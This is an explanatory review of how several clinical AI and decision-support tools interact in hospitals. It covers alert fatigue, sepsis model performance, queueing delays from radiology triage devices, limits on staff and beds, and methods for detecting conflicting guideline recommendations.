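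Something similar could have happened in the New York clinics. If clinicians acted on the same number of reminders at every visit, the acceptance rate would fall by 25% between three reminders and four, which is close to the measured 30%. They may have only had time for that many, in which case a new reminder would displace an old one. Or each visit may have had only that many reminders worth acting on, in which case the extra ones would have done little harm beyond taking time to dismiss. Acceptance rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

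### Why override rates are hard to interpret

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites an earlier review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Ancker and colleagues note that this review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. A later study of drug interaction alerts also found none.

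These results are weak evidence against overload. A comparison across studies mixes different hospitals, software and kinds of alert, which could hide a real effect. Extra alerts also have little room to raise the override rate where clinicians already override 96% of alerts.

Many overrides are also correct. If 30% of a sepsis tool's alerts are right, a clinician with perfect judgment would override the other 70%. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* describes a study of more than 157,000 alerts to 1,718 outpatient clinicians in the Boston area. The clinicians overrode 52% of the alerts, and 53% of those overrides were clinically appropriate. By that count, they wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts.

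*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that most drug alerts at a single emergency department did not fit the patient's situation and that physicians there mostly responded appropriately. Even a quick dismissal may follow some thought, since some of the doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed found alerts useful as prompts even when they overrode them almost immediately.

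If a hospital's override rate rises after it adds a model, there are at least two possible reasons. Staff may be paying less attention to good alerts, or the new model may be producing bad alerts that they are right to dismiss. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends tracking the reasons for overrides, response times and effects on safety alongside the override rate.

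### Whether the response to one alert fades

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six new reminders for at least six months each. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak followed by a drop, and the researchers thought the drop came from patients who had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

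This is weak evidence against desensitization. Six reminders is a small number, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands a year, so they may have become desensitized before the new ones appeared.

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) found that physicians' response rate declined over time. For 36 weeks, 178 physicians received alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial. According to Ancker and colleagues, the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%. The 2012 paper gives the decline as 2.7% per "time period", which Ancker and colleagues took to mean a week. But a relative decline of 2.7% a week would have left the response rate below 20%, and the paper reports a rate between 30% and 40% at the end.

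Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because physicians could have learned which patients were unsuitable and stopped responding to alerts about them. Either way, a pilot lasting only a few weeks could overstate how often staff will respond to an alert later in the year.

### The Epic Sepsis Model and its successor

Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. In the 2021 outside test that showed how many cases it missed, the model flagged 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays. About one in eight of the flagged stays (843) involved sepsis, and 183 of those involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. The model therefore flagged about 38 stays for each patient an alert was most likely to help.

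Results elsewhere were also poor on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies of the sepsis model and found an area under the curve of 0.65, close to the 2021 figure, but results varied widely between sites. In the same review, Epic's deterioration score, which a hospital might run on the same patients, did better, at 0.79 according to TechTarget.

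In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that each hospital can tune on its own records. According to Epic, 95 health-care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026).

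The second version was better at every site. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would still have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make the remaining ones more accurate.

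The four health systems replaced one version with the other and left the rest of the sepsis workflow unchanged. The study could have tested whether more accurate sepsis alerts made staff more responsive to other alerts, but it reports only on the sepsis predictions.

### Adding or removing one alert

Studies that change the number of alerts should be more informative than comparisons between clinicians. Ancker and colleagues cite one from a children's hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Pharmacists might have paid more attention to the remaining alerts, but the rate could also have fallen without any change in their behaviour. Suppose they override 93 of every 100 alerts and accept seven. If the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will still accept seven of the remaining 50, which is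 an override rate of 86%.

Two other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite fit the overload account somewhat better. In one, clinicians were more likely to override a warfarin warning inappropriately when more noncritical alerts arrived with it. In the other, a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, each additional message per week was associated with 41% lower odds of remembering a message's content. Neither study tested what happens when a hospital adds a second prediction tool.

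The most worrying trial result comes from an alert for sudden loss of kidney function. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomized 6,030 inpatients with this condition at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The alert applied a fixed rule to a blood test. For about half the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the record, until that person agreed or disagreed with it. Either response silenced it for 48 hours. For the other patients, the software logged the alert without showing it.

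Overall, the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the usual-care group.

Wilson and colleagues found no explanation for the extra deaths. Intravenous fluids, drug exposure and the number of other alerts, including those for sepsis and drug interactions, did not account for them. They thought chance was unlikely, but treated the finding as a hypothesis to test. They had planned to compare hospitals before the alert went live at either of these two, but chose to divide them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results. Those two hospitals had only 765 of the patients. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the relative risk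 of death fell from 1.82 to 1.58.

The result is a reason to test an alert at each kind of hospital that will use it, but it is weaker evidence about alert fatigue. Although the check on other alerts counts against fatigue as the cause of the deaths, the trial was poorly suited to detecting a general loss of attention. It randomized patients, so the same clinicians could treat people in both groups. If the pop-ups had made a doctor less attentive to everyone, both groups would have suffered and comparing them would not have revealed the harm. A trial that randomized clinicians or wards could detect such an effect. The death rate under usual care at the two hospitals matched their rate two years before the trial, which is some reassurance that the pop-ups did not harm both groups.

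More specific alerts have done better. A later trial from Wilson's group, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, used a pop-up that named the drugs to reconsider and appeared at most once a day for each prescriber. Clinicians stopped more of the potentially harmful drugs, and outcomes improved in one subgroup, according to Zoler (2022) in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports that prescribers in a pilot of alerts about blood thinners changed their original order after 83 of 243 alerts (34%). So clinicians don't dismiss every alert by habit, though these figures describe how they responded to the new alerts, not how the new alerts affected their responses to other alerts.

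A maker can also improve the response to its alert by making it harder to dismiss, but this has risks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes a case in which an alert that made an order nearly impossible to place caused clinically important delays in treatment. An intrusive alert may also improve its response rate by taking attention away from other tools, and this would look like a success in a trial that measured only the new alert.

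### Alerts from several AI models

Little direct evidence shows how clinicians respond to several AI models at once. Most of the studies above concern fixed rules, and their findings may not apply to AI models. A nurse can check a rule's drug allergy alert in seconds, but may have no quick way to check a risk score that combines dozens of measurements. A model's alert might therefore take more attention than a rule's, even when the nurse dismisses it. Two models may also give contradictory advice about the same patient, which someone then has to resolve.

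In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study of a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, all 14 participants raised alarm fatigue when asked about adding AI, and one estimated that 85% of the unit's existing alarms were false. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of wearable monitors and found that the devices helped staff notice deterioration earlier but also brought alarm overload. The effects on transfers to intensive care and length of stay were mixed. These studies give good reasons for concern, but they do not measure how one model changes the response to another.

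Developers have begun to estimate how many alerts a new model would produce. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* used stored records to simulate the alerts from a model for children's intensive care, then compared them with the alerts from the unit's existing warning tool. This helps a hospital choose between the two. A hospital that ran both would also need to know how many alerts would be duplicates and how staff would respond to the combined total. It could use stored records to count the duplicates, but not to determine how staff would respond.

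## Triage tools that share one reading queue

A triage device changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans but doesn't give the radiologist more time. Suppose three scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read. If a device moves the third scan to the front, that patient waits 20 minutes less and the other two each wait ten minutes more. Whether the new order is better depends on what is wrong with the other two patients, which a device that detects only one disease can't determine.

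A study that counts only patients with the target disease will record the 20 minutes saved and miss the two delays, however many patients it enrols. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier work on triage devices had this design.

In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) used timings from a Hamburg university hospital to simulate the reading of about a million chest X-rays, including normal ones. An AI system sorted the X-rays by the urgency of eight possible findings. The average time to a report fell from 80 minutes to 36 for a collapsed lung, but rose from 80 to 114 for normal X-rays. With a perfect classifier, normal X-rays would have taken 132 minutes, because none would have moved forward by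 mistake.

Delaying normal X-rays may do little harm, but any collapsed lung the AI missed went to the back of the queue with them, so the longest wait for a report on a collapsed lung grew from 890 minutes to 1,178. When Baltruschat and colleagues added a rule that moved an X-ray to the front after a maximum wait, the longest wait fell to 979 minutes and the average rose only slightly, to 38.5 minutes.

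### A model of several tools

Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, built software called multi-QuCAD to estimate these trade-offs when several triage devices share a queue. It extends QuCAD, a model of one device and one disease that Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) described in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. In one of QuCAD's examples, a device saved patients with the target disease about 36 minutes each in a busy clinic. One patient in ten had the disease, so the other nine must have lost about four minutes each, but the main measure left those nine patients out.

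Multi-QuCAD simulates one radiologist reading scans that arrive at random. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, so most are fairly short and a few are very long. At a traffic intensity of 0.8, the radiologist spends 80% of the time reading. The software puts each simulated scan into two queues, one with the triage tools and one in order of arrival, and compares how long the scan waits in each before the radiologist starts to read it.

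Hospitals can order the flagged scans in different ways. Under the paper's priority protocol, the radiologist reads all flagged scans in order of arrival before any others. Under its hierarchical protocol, scans flagged for the most urgent condition go first. When a more urgent scan arrives, the radiologist may drop the current one or finish it first.

The main experiments concern three brain conditions. Large vessel occlusion is a blockage in a major artery, which doctors usually find with CT angiography, a scan that uses dye to show the blood vessels. Subdural and subarachnoid haemorrhage are kinds of bleeding around the brain and usually show on a plain CT. Mastrianni and colleagues assumed that 30% of scans were angiograms and 70% were plain CTs, because they found no published figures. Occlusions appeared on 12.5% of the angiograms, subdural haemorrhages on 21% of the plain CTs, and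 subarachnoid haemorrhages on 5.3% of the plain CTs.

Each tool's accuracy figures came from FDA summaries. The 12 cleared occlusion devices had an average sensitivity of 92.4% and an average specificity of 91.4%. The subdural tool's figures, 93.6% and 93.4%, were averages for 12 devices that detect bleeding in the brain.

### How long an unflagged scan waits

The paper's formulas are simplest when the radiologist finishes each scan before starting another and all flagged scans form one class. The average wait for an unflagged scan is then:

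W = R / ((1 − F) × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the traffic intensity, F is the share of the radiologist's time spent on flagged scans, and R is the average time a newly arrived scan waits for the radiologist to finish the current one. R equals half the arrival rate times the average of the squared reading times.

Suppose the traffic intensity is 0.8 and readings average 30 minutes, as in the paper. A scan then arrives every 37.5 minutes on average, and the average squared reading time is 2 × 30² = 1,800. So R is ½ × 1,800 / 37.5 = 24 minutes. With no tool, F is zero and scans wait an average of 24 / 0.2 = 120 minutes.

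1. The occlusion tool flags 0.3 × (0.125 × 0.9236 + 0.875 × 0.0857) = 5.7% of all scans, counting both correct and false alarms.
2. These scans take up 0.8 × 0.057 = 0.046 of the radiologist's time, so an unflagged scan waits 24 / (0.954 × 0.2) = 126 minutes.
3. The subdural tool flags another 0.7 × (0.21 × 0.9362 + 0.79 × 0.0657) = 17.4%, which brings the total to 23.1%.
4. With both tools, F is 0.8 × 0.231 = 0.185, so an unflagged scan waits 24 / (0.815 × 0.2) = 147 minutes.

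A flagged scan waits R / (1 − F), which is 25 minutes with the occlusion tool alone and 29 with both tools. We combine the flagged and unflagged waits to find the average for patients with a given condition. With both tools, for example, 92.4% of occlusion patients wait 29 minutes and the 7.6% whom the tool misses wait 147, for an average of 38 minutes.

| Average wait in minutes | No tool | Occlusion tool only | Subdural tool only | Both tools |
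|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vessel occlusion | 120 | 33 | 139 | 38 |
| Subdural haemorrhage | 120 | 126 | 35 | 37 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 120 | 126 | 132 | 139 |

Used together, the two tools shorten the wait by more than 80 minutes for each patient with an occlusion or a subdural haemorrhage. Patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is also an emergency, wait about 19 minutes longer because neither tool is designed to detect it. The average wait across all scans is still 120 minutes. Most of the added waiting time affects patients with none of the three conditions, who make up 78% of the queue, so a hospital might reasonably accept the trade-off.

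The interaction between the two tools causes very little of the subarachnoid delay. Before rounding, it adds 139.5 − 125.7 − 132.1 + 120 = 1.7 minutes, and the rest is the sum of the delays each tool causes alone. Separate tests of the tools could therefore have predicted nearly all of the delay if they had counted these patients. For patients with an occlusion, the interaction shortens the wait. The subdural tool adds 19 minutes to their wait when it runs alone but only about six when the occlusion tool is also running.

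The delay depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. With both tools, an unflagged scan waits an extra 4 minutes at a traffic intensity of 0.5, 27 minutes at 0.8 and 71 minutes at 0.9. Waits also scale with reading time, so if readings took six minutes instead of 30, every figure in the table would be a fifth as large.

### The four experiments

The first experiment included patients with occlusions and patients with subdural haemorrhages, but used only the occlusion tool. At every traffic level, the average occlusion patient gained more time than the average subdural patient lost. The gain was largest at a false-positive rate of about 20%, where the subdural delay was under 15 minutes. At higher false-positive rates, the gain shrank and the delay grew to about 50 minutes.

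In the second experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues added the subdural tool. Subdural patients then saved time too, and occlusion patients were little affected, so a hospital that looked only at these two groups would have had good reason to install both tools. The third experiment added patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, who had substantial delays.

The hierarchical protocol saved more time for occlusion patients but made subdural patients wait somewhat longer. It didn't help patients with unflagged scans, because the same flagged scans were still ahead of theirs. Letting the radiologist interrupt a reading made both savings and delays about 25% larger at a traffic intensity of 0.8. This difference disappeared in very congested queues, where an occlusion scan is usually already waiting and interruptions are rarer.

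The fourth experiment modeled an invented department with nine conditions, four tools and five groups of images. Waits were much shorter for the four targeted conditions, and the simulation agreed with the formulas. In the third experiment, the simulation and formulas usually differed by less than 10%, but by up to 25% for patients with subarachnoid hemorrhage when reading times varied by condition. This agreement shows that the calculations are consistent, but it doesn't test the assumptions both methods share about how a department works.

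The third experiment may also exaggerate the problem for subarachnoid haemorrhage. The FDA summaries do not report accuracy for each kind of bleeding, so the experiment gives its subdural tool the average accuracy of devices that look for bleeding in general. In practice, one of those devices might also flag many subarachnoid haemorrhages. The result is more convincing as an example of what happens to any urgent condition without a tool.

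### When false alarms help

The subdural tool reads every plain CT, so it can wrongly flag a subarachnoid haemorrhage and move that patient up the queue. Mastrianni and colleagues found that as they loosened the tool's threshold, the delay for subarachnoid patients eventually became a time saving. In the fourth experiment, patients with one condition that no tool targeted were read slightly sooner because two tools with high false-positive rates read the same group of images.

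When all readings take the same time on average, the tools can't change the average wait over all scans. If all flagged scans have the same priority, a group of patients therefore waits less on average only if the tools flag its scans at a higher rate than scans overall. At the standard settings in the worked example, the tools flag 6.6% of subarachnoid haemorrhages but 23.1% of all scans, so patients with these haemorrhages wait longer on average than they would without the tools.

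To break even, the subdural tool would have to flag about 46% of the plain CTs that show no subdural haemorrhage. Unflagged scans, including those of occlusion patients the other tool missed, would then wait about 189 minutes. So false positives are a poor way to help patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, but a more specific tool can still be worse for some urgent patients.

The best threshold for one tool also depends on the other. An occlusion tool set so strictly that it flags nothing has no effect when it runs alone, but if the subdural tool is also running, occlusion patients wait 139 minutes instead of 120. The occlusion tool must then catch about 18% of occlusions to cancel this delay. In the second experiment, loosening the occlusion tool reduced the time saved for subdural patients, because more false alarms competed with their scans.

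A hospital that set its first tool's threshold before adding a second tool would therefore need to reconsider that threshold. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest tuning the two tools together. The model cannot determine how many minutes of delay for one group are worth a minute saved for another, so someone would still have to decide that.

### How well the model matches real departments

No one has checked multi-QuCAD against a real department that uses several tools. Mastrianni and colleagues explain that this would require knowing every queued patient's condition and when each scan arrived, was opened and was reported. They limited the study to one radiologist to estimate the largest likely savings and delays, although the software can simulate more than one.

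The model assumes the tools' errors are independent. This matters little in the first three experiments, where no scan passes through two tools, but it could matter when several tools read the same image. The model also treats scans as unrelated, although a patient with a suspected stroke may have both a plain CT and an angiogram.

The older, single-tool model has been tested clinically. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) examined 11,252 chest scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, taken before and after one academic medical centre introduced a triage device. They compared the average time from scan to first report for patients who had an embolism.

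| | Before | After | Observed saving (95% CI) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The model correctly predicted that the device would help much more during work hours, when scans arrived faster. But the confidence intervals are wide, and the predictions assume three radiologists, though the records didn't show how many were available. The department said three or four was typical, and with four the model predicted almost no saving during work hours. Thompson and colleagues also had to exclude nearly a third of the original scans because their recorded completion times came after their reports.

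The test covered only patients with an embolism, so it can't confirm the model's predictions for other patients. In this department, the delay to others was probably tiny. Scans showing an embolism were 0.3% of everything these radiologists read, so saving 22 minutes on each would delay the average other scan by less than ten seconds. The delays in the stroke example are large because the tools flag almost a quarter of the queue. A department could run many triage tools for rare findings and still delay other scans less than it would with two tools for common findings.

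Both models also assume that AI doesn't change how long a reading takes, but a small change in reading time can affect waits more than the order of the queue does. If readings in the worked example took 27 minutes instead of 30, unflagged scans would wait 83 minutes even with both tools running, compared with the original 120. If readings took 33 minutes, the average wait with no tools would about double to 242 minutes.

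Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, tested AI that sorted the reading list and drafted reports. Eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then read the same X-rays with the AI at least four weeks later. The median time to write a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and turnaround improved in every urgency group, including normal X-rays. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the AI session always came second, and the researchers measured turnaround from the start of a reading session, not from the scan. Still, the study shows that a triage tool can help urgent patients without delaying others if it also saves enough reading time.

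### Other teams and beds with limited capacity

Several risk scores may trigger calls to the same rapid-response team, the critical-care staff who come to a ward when a patient deteriorates. Even without alert fatigue, the team can make only so many visits in a shift. Intensive-care beds are limited too. Escobar, a researcher at the health system Kaiser Permanente, and colleagues at Columbia University used data from 21 of the system's hospitals to study a score that could prompt early transfers to intensive care. They note that such transfers might help the individual patient but crowd the unit.

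Net benefit weighs true positives against false positives. It equals (true positives − false positives × p / (1 − p)) / number of patients, where p is the lowest risk at which staff would think a visit worthwhile. At p = 20%, each false positive offsets a quarter of a true positive.

*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) adapts this measure to limited resources. Its "realized net benefit" counts only the benefit a hospital can deliver with its available staff or beds, and the hospital can calculate it before using a model in care. In the paper's example, having only three free intensive-care beds reduces the value of a model that recommends admissions. Converting surgical beds for the highest-risk patients recovers some of that value but makes each false alarm more harmful.

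Their method assesses one model, but the same arithmetic applies to two. Suppose a rapid-response team can make ten visits per shift, and each of two scores flags ten patients. Five of the first score's flags are correct, and four of the second's are. With p = 20%, and without dividing by the number of patients, the first score has a net benefit of 5 − 5/4 = 3.75 and the second has 4 − 6/4 = 2.5. The team can visit every patient flagged by either score alone.

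If the hospital runs both scores and they flag different patients, the team gets 20 calls. If the team chose ten at random, the net benefit would be about 3.1, which is half the combined 6.25 and less than the first score achieves alone. The loss would be smaller if the team could tell which calls were most urgent, and there would be no loss if both scores flagged the same patients.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how to set a threshold when capacity is limited in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. A model that flags too few patients leaves some capacity unused, while one that flags too many lets lower-risk patients take places from higher-risk ones. Using records from eight New York hospitals, they simulated a sepsis alert for a physician assistant who could check only some of 200 patients in a shift. With common fixed thresholds, the assistant missed up to 40% of the sepsis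 cases that could have been reached in time with the best threshold for each level of capacity.

The less accurate model was sometimes the better choice. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, a model with an area under the curve of 0.806 found up to 22.8% more of these cases than one with 0.826, because it did better at the thresholds relevant to that capacity. These results depend on how often an alert leads to a check, which Chan and colleagues estimated with a clinician at the hospital system.

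The model covers one alert at a time, but it includes requests for help made without an alert, and a second tool would add to those requests. In the simplest example, 100 people compete for ten places, and each has a 10% chance of asking for a place without an alert. The best policy is to flag the 30% at highest risk. If that chance rose to 30%, the best share to flag would rise to about 40%, because high-risk people would need more help to compete for places. Two departments that each tuned their own tool this way could both end up flagging more patients without having more places to offer.

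## Recommendations that conflict or duplicate one another

Even if staff had time to read every alert and visit every patient, they would still have to reconcile the tools' recommendations. Suppose the 71-year-old with the suspected clot also has heart failure. The sepsis tool's protocol calls for intravenous fluids, but a heart-failure tool recommends restricting them, and the doctor cannot do both.

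Two recommendations can each be right separately but harmful together. One tool might suggest a blood thinner for a patient's blood clot while another suggests naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for the same patient's arthritic knee. Both drugs make bleeding more likely.

Duplication occurs when two tools react to the same sign and staff treat their outputs as independent confirmation. If the clot raises this patient's pulse enough to trigger both the sepsis and deterioration alerts, a nurse may think two separate findings point to a serious infection.

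Two tools for the same condition may disagree. If a hospital runs two sepsis models, one might put a patient's risk at 35% and the other at 5%.

A doctor who sees both recommendations about fluids will notice the clash. Duplication is harder to spot because it looks like agreement.

### How much a second alert adds

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 50 had sepsis, and a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity was right in about 30% of its alerts. Suppose the hospital adds a second sepsis tool with the same accuracy. If the tools' errors are independent, both will flag 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 = 32 patients with sepsis and 0.1 × 0.1 × 950 = 9.5 without it. A patient flagged by both tools has a 32 / 41.5 = 77% chance of having sepsis. If the second tool repeats the first, the chance is still about 30%.

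| Chance of sepsis when | Errors are independent | Second tool repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools alert | 77% | 30% |
| Only one alerts | 9% | Never happens |
| Neither alerts | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Most real pairs probably fall between these extremes. If the second tool also fired for 36 of the first tool's 40 correct alerts and 48 of its 95 false ones, the chance of sepsis when both fired would be 43%. A nurse who assumed the alerts were independent would be much too confident. A hospital can use stored records to check what share of the patients who set off both alerts had sepsis.

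Knowing each tool's accuracy isn't enough to work out how often the two disagree about the same patient. Two tools with the accuracy in this example could agree on all 1,000 patients, or disagree on as many as 210 if they never made the same mistake. Wong and colleagues' comparison of Epic's two sepsis models found that the newer one was more accurate, but a hospital running both would also need to know how often they disagreed.

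### Guidelines for one disease at a time

Clinical guidelines are the best-documented precedent for these conflicts. A specialist committee usually writes each guideline for a single disease, much as a developer builds a model for a single use, but many patients have several diseases.

In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) combined guideline recommendations for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, all of moderate severity. They made her treatment as simple and cheap as they could, choosing generic drugs and using one drug for two conditions where possible. She would still have taken 12 drugs, in 19 doses at five times of day, costing $406 a month. The guidelines also recommended 14 non-drug activities.

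Several of her drugs could interfere with each other. Naproxen for her arthritis, taken with the aspirin in her diabetes treatment, would raise her risk of bleeding. Naproxen can also raise blood pressure and weaken the diuretic meant to lower it, and that diuretic may make one of her diabetes drugs less effective. Boyd and colleagues also found that two guidelines would conflict if diabetes had damaged the nerves in her feet. The osteoporosis guideline would recommend weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline cautioned that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it.

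Seven of the nine guidelines that Boyd and colleagues reviewed gave advice about patients with one additional disease, but only four gave any general guidance about patients with several. The evidence behind a guideline can have the same limitation. According to the guideline for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, trials had excluded people at high risk of bleeding.

A single hypothetical patient can show that guidelines conflict, but not how often. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) thought that studies of carefully chosen hypothetical patients probably overstated the problem, so in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* they examined 12 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England. They took every drug that the guidelines for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure recommended for long-term use,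 and looked for interactions in the standard British drug reference.

They found 133 potentially serious interactions between drugs for the diabetes guideline, 111 for heart failure and 89 for depression. The diabetes guideline mentioned two of its 133, and the heart-failure guideline mentioned none. The depression guideline warned only about bleeding when patients combine certain antidepressants with aspirin or similar painkillers.

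These numbers overstate the danger to a typical patient. "Potentially serious" describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is, and only about a fifth of the interactions involved a first-line drug. The drug reference lists all of the interactions, so a pharmacist or prescribing software could catch them. Conflicts between a drug and another disease were much rarer, at 48 across the three guidelines, and 43 of those involved chronic kidney disease. A hospital looking for conflicts between its own tools might do well to start with patients who have this disease.

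Conflicts involving the kidneys also occur in real patients. *Therapeutic Conflicts in Emergency Department Patients with Multimorbidity* reports that a diuretic recommended by one guideline conflicted with kidney failure in 23 cases, or 13.9% of the patients studied. Steroids accounted for the most conflicts (53), most often because the patient also had high blood pressure or diabetes.

Guideline writers can't fix this by covering every combination of diseases. *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, a report from an international working group that Boyd first chaired, describes how hard it is to give useful everyday advice without getting lost in thousands of combinations.

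### How a computer finds and repairs a conflict

A computer can instead check the combination a particular patient has. Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues, in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Comorbid Diseases*, represent each guideline as a flowchart of decisions and actions, then turn every path through it into a logical statement. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, looks for a treatment plan that fits both guidelines.

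One example is a patient with a clot in a deep vein and severely high blood pressure that has not yet damaged any organs. The patient has no history of severe bleeding but once had a dangerous reaction to heparin, the usual blood thinner.

1. This history leaves one path open in each flowchart. The clot guideline recommends a different blood thinner and a follow-up visit. The blood-pressure guideline recommends tablets to lower the pressure and a follow-up visit.
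2. The solver checks whether both paths can hold at once. The only action that the two guidelines share is the follow-up visit, which both recommend, so it finds no direct contradiction.
3. The program adds a rule that appears in neither guideline: NOT (severely high blood pressure AND blood thinner). Experts supplied this rule because the combination could cause bleeding in the brain.
4. The solver searches again and finds no solution, because the clot guideline requires a drug that the new rule forbids.
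5. A repair rule, also from experts, replaces the blood thinner with a filter in the large vein that carries blood up from the legs.
6. The solver now finds a plan that consists of the filter, the blood-pressure tablets and the follow-up visit.

The program can find a harmful combination only if someone has entered a rule about it. The version that Wilk and colleagues describe also handles just two guidelines at a time and can't adjust doses. *Using First-Order Logic to Represent Clinical Practice Guidelines*, by Michalowski, Wilk and colleagues, adds dose adjustment. For a patient with an ulcer and a suspected mini-stroke, their program lowers the aspirin dose from 300 mg to 250 mg and adds a drug that protects the stomach. The *ROAD2H* project records whether each treatment should raise or lower a measurement. This could reveal two treatments that work against each other even if nobody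 had listed that pair.

Turning guidelines into logic by hand is slow, so Xie and Du used a language model in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026). They worked with 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also help some patients with heart or kidney disease. The model translated about 80% of the rules correctly. Its most common mistake was losing context, such as a section heading that limited the advice to diabetics.

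After people corrected the errors, the solver found 37 pairs of rules that gave incompatible advice for exactly the same patients, and 115 pairs in which one rule covered a subgroup of the other's patients. Another 2,442 pairs conflicted only for patients who met two separate conditions. For example, one rule recommended a drug for diabetics with kidney disease, and another ruled it out for anyone with symptoms of low blood pressure.

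The last figure probably exaggerates how much the guidelines disagree. Each warning counts once for every recommendation it overlaps, so ten warnings and 50 recommendations could produce 500 conflicting pairs. Xie and Du also do not estimate how many real patients meet both conditions in each pair.

Four language models available in 2025, working without the solver, found between 8% and 19% of the conflicts in a test set, while the language model and solver together found 90%. The comparison favours the combined method because Xie and Du built the test set from that method's output, which experts then corrected. The test set could easily lack conflicts that the method had missed. Newer language models may also do better than these four.

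### Why learned risk scores are different

The solver needs rules that link a condition to an action, but a learned risk score only turns dozens of measurements into a number such as 0.34. A hospital can add a threshold, perhaps paging a nurse above 0.3, but the solver would still need a description of the patients who exceed it. For a small model, an engineer could write out the whole calculation as constraints. The solver might then find that some conceivable patient would set off two alerts at once, but this would not show how often that happens.

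Guidelines can contradict each other directly, whereas risk scores conflict through the instructions a hospital attaches to them. A patient may have both a 30% risk of sepsis and a 60% risk of fluid overload, but the hospital creates a contradiction if it tells staff to give fluids for one alert and restrict them for the other. Because these instructions are rules, the hospital could check them with a solver or have someone read them side by side. It could then run both models on stored records to count the patients who would receive conflicting instructions.

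### When a change elsewhere breaks a tool

A hospital would need to repeat such checks, because changes elsewhere in the record system can affect how a tool behaves. Decision support relies on codes that other people maintain for drugs, tests and procedures. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of US veterans' health care, describes radiology results that produced no notification because someone had used inactivated codes. In other cases, staff cancelled an order in one part of the record but it remained active in another, and a software upgrade deleted patients' recall appointments.

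Some faults may be present from the start. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the way a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body, so an alert might treat an antibiotic eye ointment like an antibiotic tablet. Some malfunctions involved false alerts and others involved missing ones.

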